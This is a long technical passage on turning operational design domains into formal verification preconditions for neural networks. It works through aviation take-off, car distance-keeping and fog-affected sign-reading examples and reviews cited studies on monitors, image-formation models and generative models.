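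A point can lie outside the domain even when each of its values is within its own range. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is an example, because an aircraft at Mach 0 is on a runway and no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues classify this point as an infeasible corner case, which is a kind of outlier, and draw the domain as an irregular pentagon instead of a rectangle. EASA uses nearly the same categories but defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one parameter. Under that definition, the point is an outlier only if the altitude range depends on speed, so a developer who specifies two independent ranges would classify it as valid.

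Checking altitude alone cannot detect an inlier, which is an erroneous value that falls inside the domain. For example, a scaling error could turn an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the domain, into 2,000 feet, which is well inside it. The model would then respond to the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing inputs from independent or dissimilar sources, such as a second altimeter, which would give a different reading.

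### Why novelty data look valid

Novelty data look valid because every listed parameter is within its limits, but the domain omits a parameter that matters. In the take-off example, the domain lists only altitude and Mach number, not air temperature. Whoever wrote it either ignored temperature or assumed it would stay as it was in the training data.

Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same speed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a take-off at 14,000 feet that would normally register as Mach 0.3 registers as 0.225, and the model responds as it would to an ordinary take-off at 0.225. The effect is real, but the numbers are illustrative and exaggerate it. For temperature alone to cause that drop, the air would have to be about 200 °C hotter than usual at that height. Air 30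 °C hotter would lower the reading to about 0.28. Hot air is also thinner, which reduces lift and engine thrust.

More training on the same inputs cannot solve the problem. The network receives only the pair $x$ of altitude and Mach number, so its output $f(x)$ is the same at every temperature $t$. If the correct output $g(x,t)$ differs between two temperatures $t_1$ and $t_2$, then $f(x)$ must be wrong for at least one of them.

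A formal proof doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a verifier has proved that $f(x)$ satisfies the requirement $Q$ for every $x$ in the model's domain. The hot-weather take-off is in that domain, so the output satisfies $Q$. But the engineers wrote $Q$ with ordinary temperatures in mind, and an output that satisfies it may be unsafe in hot air. This differs from an input outside the domain, about which the proof gives no information.

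Checks in operation are unlikely to detect novelty data, which differ in a parameter the developers did not list, because the checks compare only the listed parameters with their limits. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the system could detect such data, the developers would already have included the relevant parameter. They make an exception for novelty data that push the model's output outside its permitted range, which an output monitor could catch. Otherwise, developers have to rely on carefully identifying every parameter that matters during development, and then on analysing data from testing and service.

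Once the developers know that temperature is the missing parameter, they have two remedies. They can add a temperature limit to the domain, so that a thermometer can show when conditions are unsuitable and the hottest take-offs become ordinary outliers. Or they can retrain the network with temperature as a third input, but any proof then has to cover a three-dimensional domain instead of a two-dimensional one.

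### How the two traditions differ

The road and aviation standards apply the term "ODD" to different levels of a system. J3016 defines the ODD for a driving feature, which involves the whole car, including its sensors, software and brakes. A sign-reading network inside that feature has no ODD of its own. EASA's guidance uses "OD" for the description at a comparable level and "ODD" for the description of the constituent. Kaakai and colleagues apply the term one level lower, to the single model. Verifiers also work on single models, so a proof corresponds more naturally to the aviation scheme. A car developer has to work out separately what a rainfall limit in the feature's ODD means for the sign-reading network.

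Car manufacturers also have more freedom than aircraft developers to choose the domain. A car's ODD is largely a product decision, so a manufacturer can offer a feature only for dry motorways in daylight. The car's fallback then determines what happens when it starts to rain. An aircraft developer starts from the operating conditions of the whole product. For large aeroplanes, the European certification specifications require the applicant to identify the operating and environmental conditions, and EASA's wider definition of foreseeable conditions includes emergencies. A team building a learned component can still give it a narrow ODD, but comparing that ODD with the documented OD shows which conditions it leaves out.

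Kaakai and colleagues contrast their "data-centric" approach with the scenario-based approach of the car industry. The car industry uses a description of the domain to derive situations to test, while they use it to derive requirements on data, such as which ranges the training set must represent and which points it must exclude. Data categories fit formal properties of the network alone, because a data point resembles a single network input. A scenario extends over time and includes other vehicles, so it is closer to the initial states and disturbances needed to state a closed-loop property.

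The road and aviation approaches partly overlap. EASA's concept of operations also includes operational scenarios, which take place within the OD, and some aviation researchers have borrowed from the road standards. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, notes that EASA prescribes no format for an OD or ODD, and builds a tabular one based on ISO 34503. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, derives the constituent's ODD from the concept of operations, the OD and a breakdown of the system's functions, and tries the method on a neural network for collision avoidance. If such formats become common, the main remaining difference may be the level of the system to which the domain applies.

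### From operating conditions to network inputs

Neither road nor aviation standards directly define the set of inputs that a verifier needs. For example, a road ODD may allow rainfall of up to 10 mm/h without specifying which images a camera-based sign reader can receive in such rain. Even if the ODD is machine-readable, a program can compare a scenario's stated rainfall with the limit but cannot use the limit to decide whether a given array of pixels belongs to the domain.

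EASA's parameters for brightness, contrast and blur come closer to a formula, because software can measure them in an image. But almost any scene can have a given brightness, including one with no runway. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, will need a "semantic approach". This means defining them by what the image shows, such as a runway in light fog, rather than by a formula.

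The take-off example is much easier, because altitude and Mach number are both parameters of the domain and inputs of the model. The developer still has to match the network's units and scaling. If the network takes altitude in feet but an engineer writes the precondition in metres, the upper limit becomes 4,572 instead of 15,000. A proof over that range would leave out more than two-thirds of the intended altitudes, and the verifier's output would not show the mistake.

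Other parts of an ODD cannot be expressed as a precondition on the network's inputs. The requirement that no actuator has failed is a system health condition, and a network that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot tell whether it holds. The developer has to record the condition as an assumption alongside the proof and have another part of the aircraft check it. A precondition also leaves out the distributions in an aviation ODD, just as it would leave out the speech recogniser's expected mix of speakers.

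## How is an operating domain written as constraints on measured quantities?

If a network's inputs are physical measurements, a developer can write its operating domain as inequalities on those inputs. The conversion has six steps: choose the attributes that reach the network, set a range for each, add the dependencies between them, split the domain where its rules contain "or", widen it for sensor error, and rescale it to the numbers the network uses. The take-off model required little of this work because its two inputs were also the two parameters of its domain. More often, the network receives quantities that other software calculates from the ODD's attributes, and ranges that were independent in the ODD become linked.

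Take a distance-keeping controller, which speeds a car up or slows it down behind another car. Its ODD might look like this.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How it reaches the network |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 0–36 m/s | Directly, as $v$ |
| Speed of the car ahead | 0–36 m/s | Only through the closing speed, $c$ |
| Gap between the cars | 5–150 m | Directly |
| Weather | Dry | Not at all |
| Brakes | No fault | Not at all |

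### Ranges and dependencies

Let $u$ be the speed of the car ahead, so that $c=v-u$. The ODD has no row for closing speed, so the developer has to work out its range. The highest value, 36 m/s, occurs when the car approaches a stationary one at full speed. The lowest, −36 m/s, occurs when the car stands still and the one ahead pulls away at full speed. The ranges of $v$ (0 to 36) and $c$ (−36 to 36) form a box with area $36\times72=2{,}592$.

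Half of this box lies outside the ODD. Since $u=v-c$ must be between 0 and 36, the closing speed has to satisfy

$$v-36\le c\le v.$$

At any own speed, $c$ can therefore vary by only 36 m/s, which leaves an area of 1,296. The point $v=5$, $c=30$ is in the box, but the car ahead would have to be reversing at 90 km/h.

The developer had to eliminate $u$ because VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, can refer only to a network's inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, automate this step. Their compiler takes a property written in the quantities an engineer cares about and solves for those quantities in terms of the network's inputs. In their example, a network receives the sum and the difference of two quantities, and the compiler recovers each quantity from them. This works only if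 the compiler can solve the equations. A compiler limited to linear arithmetic could handle a network that receives the closing speed, but not one that receives the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

### An impossible counterexample

Suppose that at a gap of 40 m, the network commands an acceleration, in m/s², of

$$a=0.1\,(28-v)-0.2\,c.$$

This pulls the car towards 28 m/s and reduces its acceleration in proportion to the closing speed. A real network would be far more complicated, but a single neuron is enough here. The designer requires that the car never accelerate while it is closing at 10 m/s or more, so $a\le0$ whenever $c\ge10$.

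The developer asks the verifier for an input with $c\ge10$ and $a>0$. Over the whole box, the verifier can return $v=0$, $c=10$, where $a=0.8$. The arithmetic is correct, but the car is stationary and the one ahead is reversing towards it at 36 km/h, which the ODD rules out. Once the developer adds the constraint $c\le v$, the largest possible acceleration is −0.2, at $v=c=10$, which proves the property.

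*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the query language a formal grammar that allows arithmetic between inputs, so a developer can write $c\le v$ directly. However, verifiers handle boxes most efficiently, which is one reason Jin and colleagues generate only boxes. For a tool that accepts only boxes, the developer can cover the domain with twelve of them, each spanning 3 m/s of own speed and together following the slanted edges in steps. The property holds on all twelve, and their total area exceeds that of the domain by about 8%, compared with 100% for the single box.

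Another option is to add a layer in front of the network to calculate $c$ from $v$ and $u$. The verifier then works with $v$ and $u$, whose domain is exactly a square. The drawback is that the verified file differs from the deployed one. Roy and colleagues raise the same objection to merging networks for verification.

Some constraints relate measured quantities nonlinearly. A car braking at 6 m/s² behind one moving at constant speed needs $c^2/12$ metres to stop closing, where $c$ is the closing speed in m/s. At 20 m/s, that is 33 m. No controller can prevent a crash from a shorter gap, so a safety proof has to exclude those states. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, verify a cruise-control network with such a precondition on relative position and speed. Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, so the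 paper's tool approximates the nonlinear ones with straight pieces and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. Depending on the network and the approximation, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds either to prove the property for trips of any length or to find every region that violated it.

### Rules that contain "or"

Suppose the firm decides that its controller can handle cars slower than 10 m/s only if its own speed is at most 25 m/s. The domain then requires $v\le25$ or $u\ge10$, and the second condition becomes $c\le v-10$ in the network's inputs. This removes a rectangular corner from the square of permitted speeds. The remaining L-shape is not convex, because a straight line between two permitted points can pass through forbidden ones. The smallest convex shape containing it includes half of the removed corner.

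The developer therefore splits the domain into two convex regions and runs a query on each. The property holds only if neither query finds a counterexample. The number of queries can grow quickly. For example, ten independent rules with two alternatives each give 1,024 combinations. In a collision-avoidance case study, Teuber and colleagues calculate that simple expansion could produce up to 39 trillion queries. Their method groups the cases by input region first and needs about 19,000.

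All of this assumes that somebody knows the dependencies. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider some of them almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather. They derive the domain from recorded data instead, scoring each condition by its closeness to recorded ones. In one test, they removed a region from a set of collision-avoidance data and checked whether the derived domain excluded it. A convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the removed region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied examples of what to exclude.

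A domain derived in this way depends heavily on what the data contain. When Christensen and colleagues compared their derived domain with the known domain of a vertical collision-avoidance system, it left out around 40% of the valid test points, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the known domain. They also note that any unsafe conditions in the data stay inside the derived domain. Its boundary is also curved, so a developer would have to approximate it before using a standard verifier. Jin and colleagues avoid curved boundaries by training a decision tree on the data, since each path through the tree defines a box.

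### A rule about rain

The firm now wants to allow driving in rain, with the vehicle's own speed at most 25 m/s. The ODD becomes "dry and $v\le36$, or raining and $v\le25$". The network has no rain input, so the developer can describe each case only by the values of $v$ and $c$ that can occur in it. The precondition is the union of the two regions. Here the rain region lies inside the dry one, so if the requirement is the same in all weather, the existing proof also covers rain.

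But wet roads lengthen stopping distances, so the designer may want the car to stop accelerating earlier, at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The union then has two parts with different postconditions:

- For $v\le25$, it may be raining, so $a\le0$ whenever $c\ge8$.
- For $25<v\le36$, it must be dry, so $a\le0$ whenever $c\ge10$.

The network fails the first condition because at $v=c=8$, a car approaching a stationary one accelerates at 0.4 m/s². This counterexample can occur, and it matters in rain. The developer can retrain the network to be more cautious below 25 m/s, but it will then be just as cautious on dry days as in rain. Or the developer can add a rain input and verify a larger domain.

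### Attributes the network never receives

The same reasoning applies to any attribute that the network does not receive. Let $x$ be the network's inputs, $h$ the hidden attributes, $O$ the ODD, and $R$ the requirement on the output. The developer needs

$$\forall x,h:\;(x,h)\in O\Rightarrow R(x,h,f(x)).$$

As with air temperature in the take-off example, the output $f(x)$ is the same for every $h$, so it must meet the requirement for every value of $h$ that the ODD allows together with $x$. The developer can either prove that it does or narrow the allowed values of $h$ and have another part of the system enforce the limit.

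Brakes need the second approach because no acceleration command is safe for every possible brake fault. The developer therefore assumes working brakes and relies on the car to detect faults and hand over control.

The rain rule needs both approaches. The proof covers the network's behaviour below 25 m/s in rain but does not keep the car below that speed, so the car also needs a rain sensor and a speed limiter. If the limiter fails and the car reaches 30 m/s in rain, $v$ and $c$ can still lie within the dry region, so a check on those two inputs alone can miss that the wet-weather requirement has no proof at that speed.

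The limiter also needs a measurable definition of rain. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) cites a language in which an engineer can define "light rain" by limits on droplet size and rain rate.

### Sensor error and scaling

So far, $v$ and $c$ have been true speeds, but the network receives readings. Suppose the own-speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the closing-speed reading by 0.25 m/s. A true closing speed of 10 can appear as 9.75, and the constraint $c\le v$ loosens to $c\le v+0.75$ because the two errors can add. Under the original dry-weather requirement, the worst readings are $v=9$ and $c=9.75$, where $a=-0.05$. The property still holds, but the margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because widening each inequality separately admits a few pairs of readings that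 no permitted state could produce.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) includes both sensor error and scaling in a complete proof. In its example, a car steers against a crosswind on a road 6 metres wide. The car can be up to 3 metres from the centre line and the sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, so the precondition covers readings from −3.25 to 3.25. The network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the software converts each reading $x$ to $(x+4)/8$. The engineer writes the property in metres and states the scaling formula once, and the tool converts the limits to about 0.094 and 0.906 for the verifier. The verified property and a proof about the car's motion together show that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor stays within its error limit.

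Scaling constraints by hand is error-prone. If the distance-keeping network receives $r=v/36$ and $s=(c+36)/72$, the constraint $c\le v$ becomes $s\le(r+1)/2$ before widening. An engineer who copied it as $s\le r$ would exclude the point $v=c=10$, where $r\approx0.28$ and $s\approx0.64$. The proof would then not cover that point, which is the worst case in the dry domain.

Rounding can also remove valid inputs. The limit $c\ge10$ corresponds to $s\ge0.63888\ldots$, and rounding this up to 0.64 would exclude closing speeds between 10 and 10.08 m/s. The developer should always round outwards, so that the precondition is slightly too large. Roy and colleagues have each query declare whether its numbers are real or floating-point, which makes the assumption about rounding explicit. But their type system cannot detect swapped inputs, because it identifies values by position and both speeds have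 the same type.

### The pyCASX tables

Werner's 2026 framework applies the first of these steps to pyCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system with separate networks for vertical and horizontal advisories. The framework starts with a table for the whole system's OD, selects the attributes relevant to each network's task, and "projects" them into quantities that the network can take as input.

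In the OD, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical networks use only the difference between their altitudes. Werner derives the limit on this difference from the maximum vertical rate, 5,000 feet per minute, and the longest time considered before the aircraft lose separation, 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at that rate, they close 10,000 feet in a minute, so the limit is ±10,000 feet. The 122,000-foot limit on horizontal distance fits the same reasoning, since two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each close about 121,500 feet in a minute.

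The altitude range also shows the effect of a hidden attribute. Within the OD, an aircraft at 30,000 feet can meet another 10,000 feet below it, but an aircraft at 10,000 feet cannot. The network does not receive absolute altitude, so the precondition has to keep the full range.

The finished ODD for the vertical networks lists 16 attributes, but the original training data describe an encounter with only four measurements. Most of the other attributes, such as airspace class and aircraft type, cannot appear in a precondition, so the developer has to treat them as assumptions. Some of these assumptions are strong. The table sets GPS error to zero, which skips the widening step, and also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero. An aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute moves 83 feet during each second of delay, which is a large distance when a near mid-air collision means passing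 within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

Werner acknowledges that the tables cannot express conditions on several parameters at once, so they allow every combination of the listed values. A table of own speed and lead speed would still describe the square in the first version of the distance-keeping ODD exactly, since the dependency appears only when the developer converts lead speed to closing speed. But the table could not express the rule about slow cars or the one about rain.

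EASA's MLEAP research project described a domain for the same kind of task with only six ranges. Werner considers this insufficient, partly because it omits aircraft type and so would allow helicopters into the training data. For a verifier, though, the six ranges are nearly a finished precondition. Much of the longer table consists of assumptions that other parts of the system must guarantee, and a developer needs these as well as the ranges.

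### From an ODD model to a monitor

Torens and colleagues use the ODD to generate a specification for a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether conditions lie within the declared domain. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical model, and software translates each limit into a trigger that fires when a measurement crosses it.

One of their test cases is a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. Its ODD allows altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll up to 10 degrees. The drone's log records altitude in millimetres above sea level, so the altitude limits must be converted to millimetres and offset by the height of the ground. In the published example, the triggers fire below 200 and above 230 metres, which implies ground at 180 metres. An engineer still has to match each attribute to the right column of the log by hand.

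The monitor found an altitude violation in logs from real flights. The researchers also tested it on a simulated Boeing 737, which they deliberately steered outside its limits. Attributes such as cloudiness are harder to monitor because no single sensor measures them. Torens and colleagues conclude that a system cannot safely use the learned component if it has no way to determine an attribute.

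## How is an operating domain written as constraints on images?

A developer usually writes the domain as limits on a few properties of the scene, such as fog density or camera angle, because limits on the pixels themselves don't work. A function called an image-formation model turns those properties into the pixels the network receives, and the verifier checks every value within the limits. For the distance-keeping controller, converting the ODD into network inputs took only algebra. For a camera, the conversion depends on how light, lenses and software produce an image, so the proof applies to the real camera only as far as the image-formation model describes that process correctly.

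### Why "daylight, light rain" is not a set of images

Suppose the ODD of a road-sign reader allows "daylight, light rain". Let $h$ be the real camera, which turns a complete scene $w$ into an image, and let $O$ be the set of permitted scenes. The permitted images are then

$$\{\,x : x=h(w)\ \text{for some } w\in O\,\}.$$

Nobody can compute this set. The image depends on every raindrop, reflection and speck of dirt on the lens, so there is no formula for $h$, and nobody can list all the scenes in $O$.

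Giving a condition a numerical limit does not turn it into a constraint on images, as the earlier example of rainfall up to 10 mm/h showed. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a formal ODD for automotive perception whose description of the environment can include a minimum illumination of 500 lux. That limit applies to the light in the scene. A camera that receives a tenth of the light and keeps its shutter open ten times as long records roughly the same pixel values. The same image can therefore come from a scene inside the ODD or from one outside it.

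Rabe avoids this problem by working with recorded images. The formal ODD is a set of scenarios, each of which combines the motion of the vehicle, the motion of other road users and the environment. Logical rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A "support" function links each scenario to the images in a dataset that show it. The developer can use these links to find scenarios with too few images and to choose starting images for local proofs. But the method covers only recorded and labelled images, while verification must also cover the images in between.

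### From pixels to scene parameters

An image-formation model $g(\theta,s)$ has two arguments. The scene parameters $\theta$ can vary, and $s$ describes whatever stays fixed, such as a photograph taken in clear air or the layout of a runway. If $\Theta$ is the permitted range of the parameters, the property becomes

$$\forall\theta\in\Theta:\;Q\big(f(g(\theta,s))\big).$$

The precondition now limits $\theta$ instead of thousands of pixels, and $\theta$ may be a single number. If $g$ uses only operations that the verifier supports, the developer can place it in front of the network and verify the two together. ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls for "relevant proxy specifications" where single inputs have no meaning, and a precondition on $\theta$ is one way to write such a specification as a formula.

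Like a local property, this property holds for a single $s$, such as one photograph. How many photographs are enough depends on how well they cover the operating domain.

### A fog example

Fog dims the light from an object and adds light of its own by scattering daylight towards the camera. Let $x$ be a pixel's brightness in clear air, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $A$ be the brightness of the fog. In the standard model, the pixel becomes

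$$t\,x+(1-t)\,A,\qquad t=\exp(-3.912\,d/V),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $V$ is the visibility and $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The constant comes from defining visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 2%, since $\exp(-3.912)=0.02$.

For a sign 50 metres away in white fog ($A=1$) with a visibility of 200 metres, $t$ is about 0.38. A dark pixel with $x=0.2$ becomes 0.70, and a light pixel with $x=0.8$ becomes 0.92.

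If the ODD allows any visibility of 200 metres or more, $t$ ranges from 0.38 to 1. The simplest precondition is a box that lets the dark pixel vary from 0.2 to 0.70 and the light pixel from 0.8 to 0.92. But the box lets the pixels vary independently, so it includes images that fog cannot produce, because $t$ is the same for everything at one distance. In one such image, the dark lettering has faded to 0.70 while the light background, at the same distance, is still at 0.8. In others, one dark pixel is at 0.2 and its neighbour is at 0.70.

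Suppose the sign reader works whenever the light and dark pixels differ by at least 0.15. Within the box, the difference can fall to 0.10, so the verifier returns a counterexample. If the developer instead keeps $t$ as one variable shared by all the pixels, the difference is $0.6t$, which never falls below 0.23, so the property holds. For a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 1,024 dimensions, while the foggy images lie along a single line.

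The developer can convert the limit on $V$ to a limit on $t$ before running the verifier, so the verifier does not have to handle the exponential here. Objects at different distances are harder to handle because each distance has its own $t$. At 100 metres, $t$ is the square of its value at 50 metres, so in the thickest permitted fog it is 0.14. All the pixel values still depend on one number, but together they trace a curve that most verifiers have to approximate.

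The definition of visibility also matters. Meteorologists often use 5% contrast instead of 2%, which changes the constant to 2.996.

| | Clear air | $V=200$ m, 2% contrast | $V=200$ m, 5% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ at 50 m | 1 | 0.376 | 0.473 |
| Dark pixel | 0.2 | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Light pixel | 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

If the ODD uses the 2% definition and the engineer who writes the precondition uses the 5% one, the proof covers values of $t$ only down to $0.473$, which is a visibility of 261 metres by the ODD's definition. It therefore leaves out visibilities between 200 and 261 metres, the thickest fog the ODD allows, although both documents state a limit of 200 metres.

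### How closely must the model match the camera?

The fog formula describes light intensity, but many cameras do not store pixel values in proportion to it. They apply a curve that brightens dark areas, typically close to a power of 1/2.2. For such a camera, an engineer should convert the pixel value to light intensity, apply the fog formula and convert back. The dark pixel then becomes 0.81 instead of 0.70, and 0.81 is outside the range the proof covered.

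A developer can allow for some mismatch by adding a tolerance. If every real pixel is within $e$ of the model's prediction for every permitted $\theta$, then a proof about all images within $e$ of $g(\theta,s)$ also covers the real camera. In the fog example, an error of $e$ in each of the two pixels can reduce the difference between them by $2e$. That difference is 0.226 in the thickest fog and the sign reader needs 0.15, so it can tolerate an $e$ of up to 0.038. The camera's curve alone shifts the dark pixel by 0.11, which exceeds that limit. A verifier can't prove that a given $e$ is large enough, because that is a claim about the physical world, but measurements can support it.

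A model that fits images well on average may still misrepresent how a condition affects the network. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried the same type of fog model on steering networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator. In the road area of the image, the model accounted for about 85% of the variation in the simulator's own fog images ($R^2=0.848$). However, the model's fog changed the networks' outputs far more than the simulator's fog did, and models of night failed in the same way. Ghalan and colleagues therefore abandoned the formulas. Their result suggests that a developer should compare the network's outputs on modelled and real images as well as the images themselves.

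### Transformations of an existing image

The most direct way to build $g$ is to transform a photograph. Photometric transformations change its brightness, contrast or colour, and geometric ones move its pixels.

Some early work handled weather by enumeration. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) notes that simple transformations reproduce fog and rain poorly, so it lays a fog mask over the image and smooths the mask by varying amounts. Because the smoothing has a limited number of settings, a program can check them all.

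In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat haze as a continuous range, in which an image $x$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon C$, where $C$ is the haze colour. This is the fog formula with $\varepsilon=1-t$ and every object at the same distance. They extended a verifier so that all pixels share the single variable $\varepsilon$, and applied it to two small classifiers of German speed-limit signs. For each of 30 images, they calculated how much haze and how much independent pixel change each classifier could withstand.

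The pixel and haze measures often ranked the classifiers differently. On one image, the second classifier withstood pixel changes three times as large as the first did (0.006 against 0.002), but less haze (0.525 against 0.623). On another, the pixel limits were equal at 0.002, but the first classifier withstood twice as much haze. A developer who chose a classifier by the usual pixel measure could pick the one that handles fog worse.

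These haze levels do not correspond directly to an ODD. If the sign in the first image is 50 metres away, a level of 0.623 means a visibility of about 200 metres, but if it is 100 metres away, the level means 400 metres. The top of the range is also a problem, because at $\varepsilon=1$ the picture is a single flat colour and no longer contains a sign. Two of Paterson and colleagues' larger classifiers assign this picture to one particular speed limit, which makes that class look almost immune to haze.

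Ghalan and colleagues replace the formula with two simulator images taken from the same position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The verified set contains every blend of the two, from 0% to 100% strength. They leave out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed images cannot represent. This makes light rain harder to specify than fog, even in simulation.

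For each blend, the verifier bounds how far the steering can move from its value in clear conditions. Ghalan and colleagues average this deviation along the road and compare it with a tolerance, the largest steady deviation that keeps the car in its lane. On a simulated highway, the results agreed with test drives in every case. On a second road, the average deviation of a network trained only in clear conditions was 69% of the tolerance in full fog but 101% at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 0.60. Checking only the two images being blended would have missed both cases above 100%.

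Ghalan and colleagues also use these results to explain why the car left its lane in test drives on that road. But the drives used full-strength conditions, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance, so the excess deviation at intermediate strengths does not explain the lane departures.

A blend also differs from real fog of medium density. In the fog example, blending clear air with a 41% share of fog at 200-metre visibility gives $t=0.74$ at 50 metres and 0.65 at 100 metres. Uniform fog with $t=0.74$ at 50 metres would have $t=0.55$ at 100 metres, so distant objects in the blend are too clear. A proof over the blends may therefore not cover real medium-density fog, and a counterexample found among the blends may not occur on a road.

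Letting fog strength vary independently from moment to moment can admit unrealistic inputs, just as letting pixels vary independently can. Ghalan and colleagues let the strength differ at each of 133 positions along the second road, so the fog can go from nothing to full strength within about 14 metres. The verifier then did not certify a network that had driven the road successfully in fog, although no constant strength along the whole road took the network out of tolerance. The stricter condition is safe to use, but it can reject a network because of weather that changes implausibly fast.

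Geometric transformations need an extra step, because a moved pixel rarely lands exactly on the grid. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, define them in three parts: a rule that traces each new pixel back to a point in the original image, interpolation between the pixels around that point, and an optional change of brightness and contrast. If neighbouring pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8, a shift of $r$ pixels, with $0 \le r \le 1$, gives a value of $0.2+0.6r$. For a rotation, the value is a curved function of the angle, and the formula changes whenever the point crosses into a new group of pixels. The DeepG method therefore bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle.

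Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a limit that lets each pixel change independently would have to be too wide to be useful. They also let different objects move differently. In a simulated pendulum with two arms, the second arm rotates about its own joint while the first carries it along. The image consists of flat cut-outs, which suits a two-dimensional pendulum, but a real camera moving sideways around a parked van reveals surfaces that the original photograph does not contain.

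### Camera geometry

If an object is flat and its dimensions are known, a developer can calculate its image from the camera's position. Runway markings and road signs have standard shapes, and the pinhole camera model describes where each corner appears in the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) wrote this geometry as network layers and placed them in front of a controller that lands an aircraft. An existing verifier could then work with the aircraft's position instead of its camera images.

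*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses a similar model to train and check networks that estimate the camera's position and orientation. The model projects the corners of each shape onto the sensor, computes which pixels lie inside it, and combines the shapes into a black-and-white image. The model has no learned parameters, so anyone can check it against the camera's specifications and the sign's dimensions.

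The precondition is a range of camera positions. For a slow-vehicle sign, the camera is between 35 centimetres and 1.5 metres away, with limits on sideways movement and tilt. Santa Cruz and colleagues calculated the network's position error at each of 1.58 million grid points. The largest error was 375 millimetres, and they added 58 millimetres to cover positions between the points, giving a bound of about 434 millimetres. For a 30-centimetre model of runway markings seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the bound was just over 2 metres, which is much too loose for guiding a landing.

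The allowance for positions between grid points assumes that the image changes by a limited amount as the camera moves. A black-and-white image changes in jumps as pixels flip, so this assumption can hold only for movements above some minimum size.

Santa Cruz and colleagues compared the sign's predicted images with images from a real event camera, which records changes in brightness. At 640 by 480 pixels, the corners differed by up to about 3 pixels. To allow for such differences, their guarantee permits up to a set number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image. A large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting can make more pixels wrong than that, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The model handles position well, but another part of the system has to check the assumptions about daylight and rain.

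### Learned generators

Many scenes are too complicated to describe with geometry, so some researchers train a network to generate the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that another network cannot tell from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers for everything else that varies, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

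Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands in each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen limits.

Those limits partly reflect the generator's weaknesses. In early results, it often produced flawed images when the latent numbers were near −1 or 1, the ends of their range. Katz and colleagues therefore narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the original square. To check what the generator misses, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce, and narrowing the range made little difference to the result. But all the training images came from a flight simulator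 and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway. The measurement gives no evidence about other runways, weather or times of day.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a similar idea to two networks that steer a simulated car. They use a variational autoencoder, which compresses each 80-by-64-pixel image to eight numbers and then reconstructs it. They place the reconstructing half in front of the steering network, so the combined network takes the eight numbers as input. To define the input domain, they group images by steering action, draw a convex shape around each group's points in the eight-dimensional space, and enlarge it slightly.

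Both steering networks satisfied all five properties on clear images. When brightness varied from 50% to 150%, the larger network failed a safety property that requires positive steering for images in the positive-steering group. Nearly all the successful proofs took less than a second. Proofs directly on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds, but the two methods cover different sets of images.

These proofs depend on how the groups were formed. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the actions as recordings from the simulator's autopilot, but their formal definition selects images by the steering network's own output. Under that definition, if the network wrongly steers right at a left-hand bend, the image would join the right-turn group and the proof would not expose the error. They also assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction barely changes the steering, aiming for a change of about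 1%. Developers can measure the change on recorded images, but the proof does not establish that it is small for other images.

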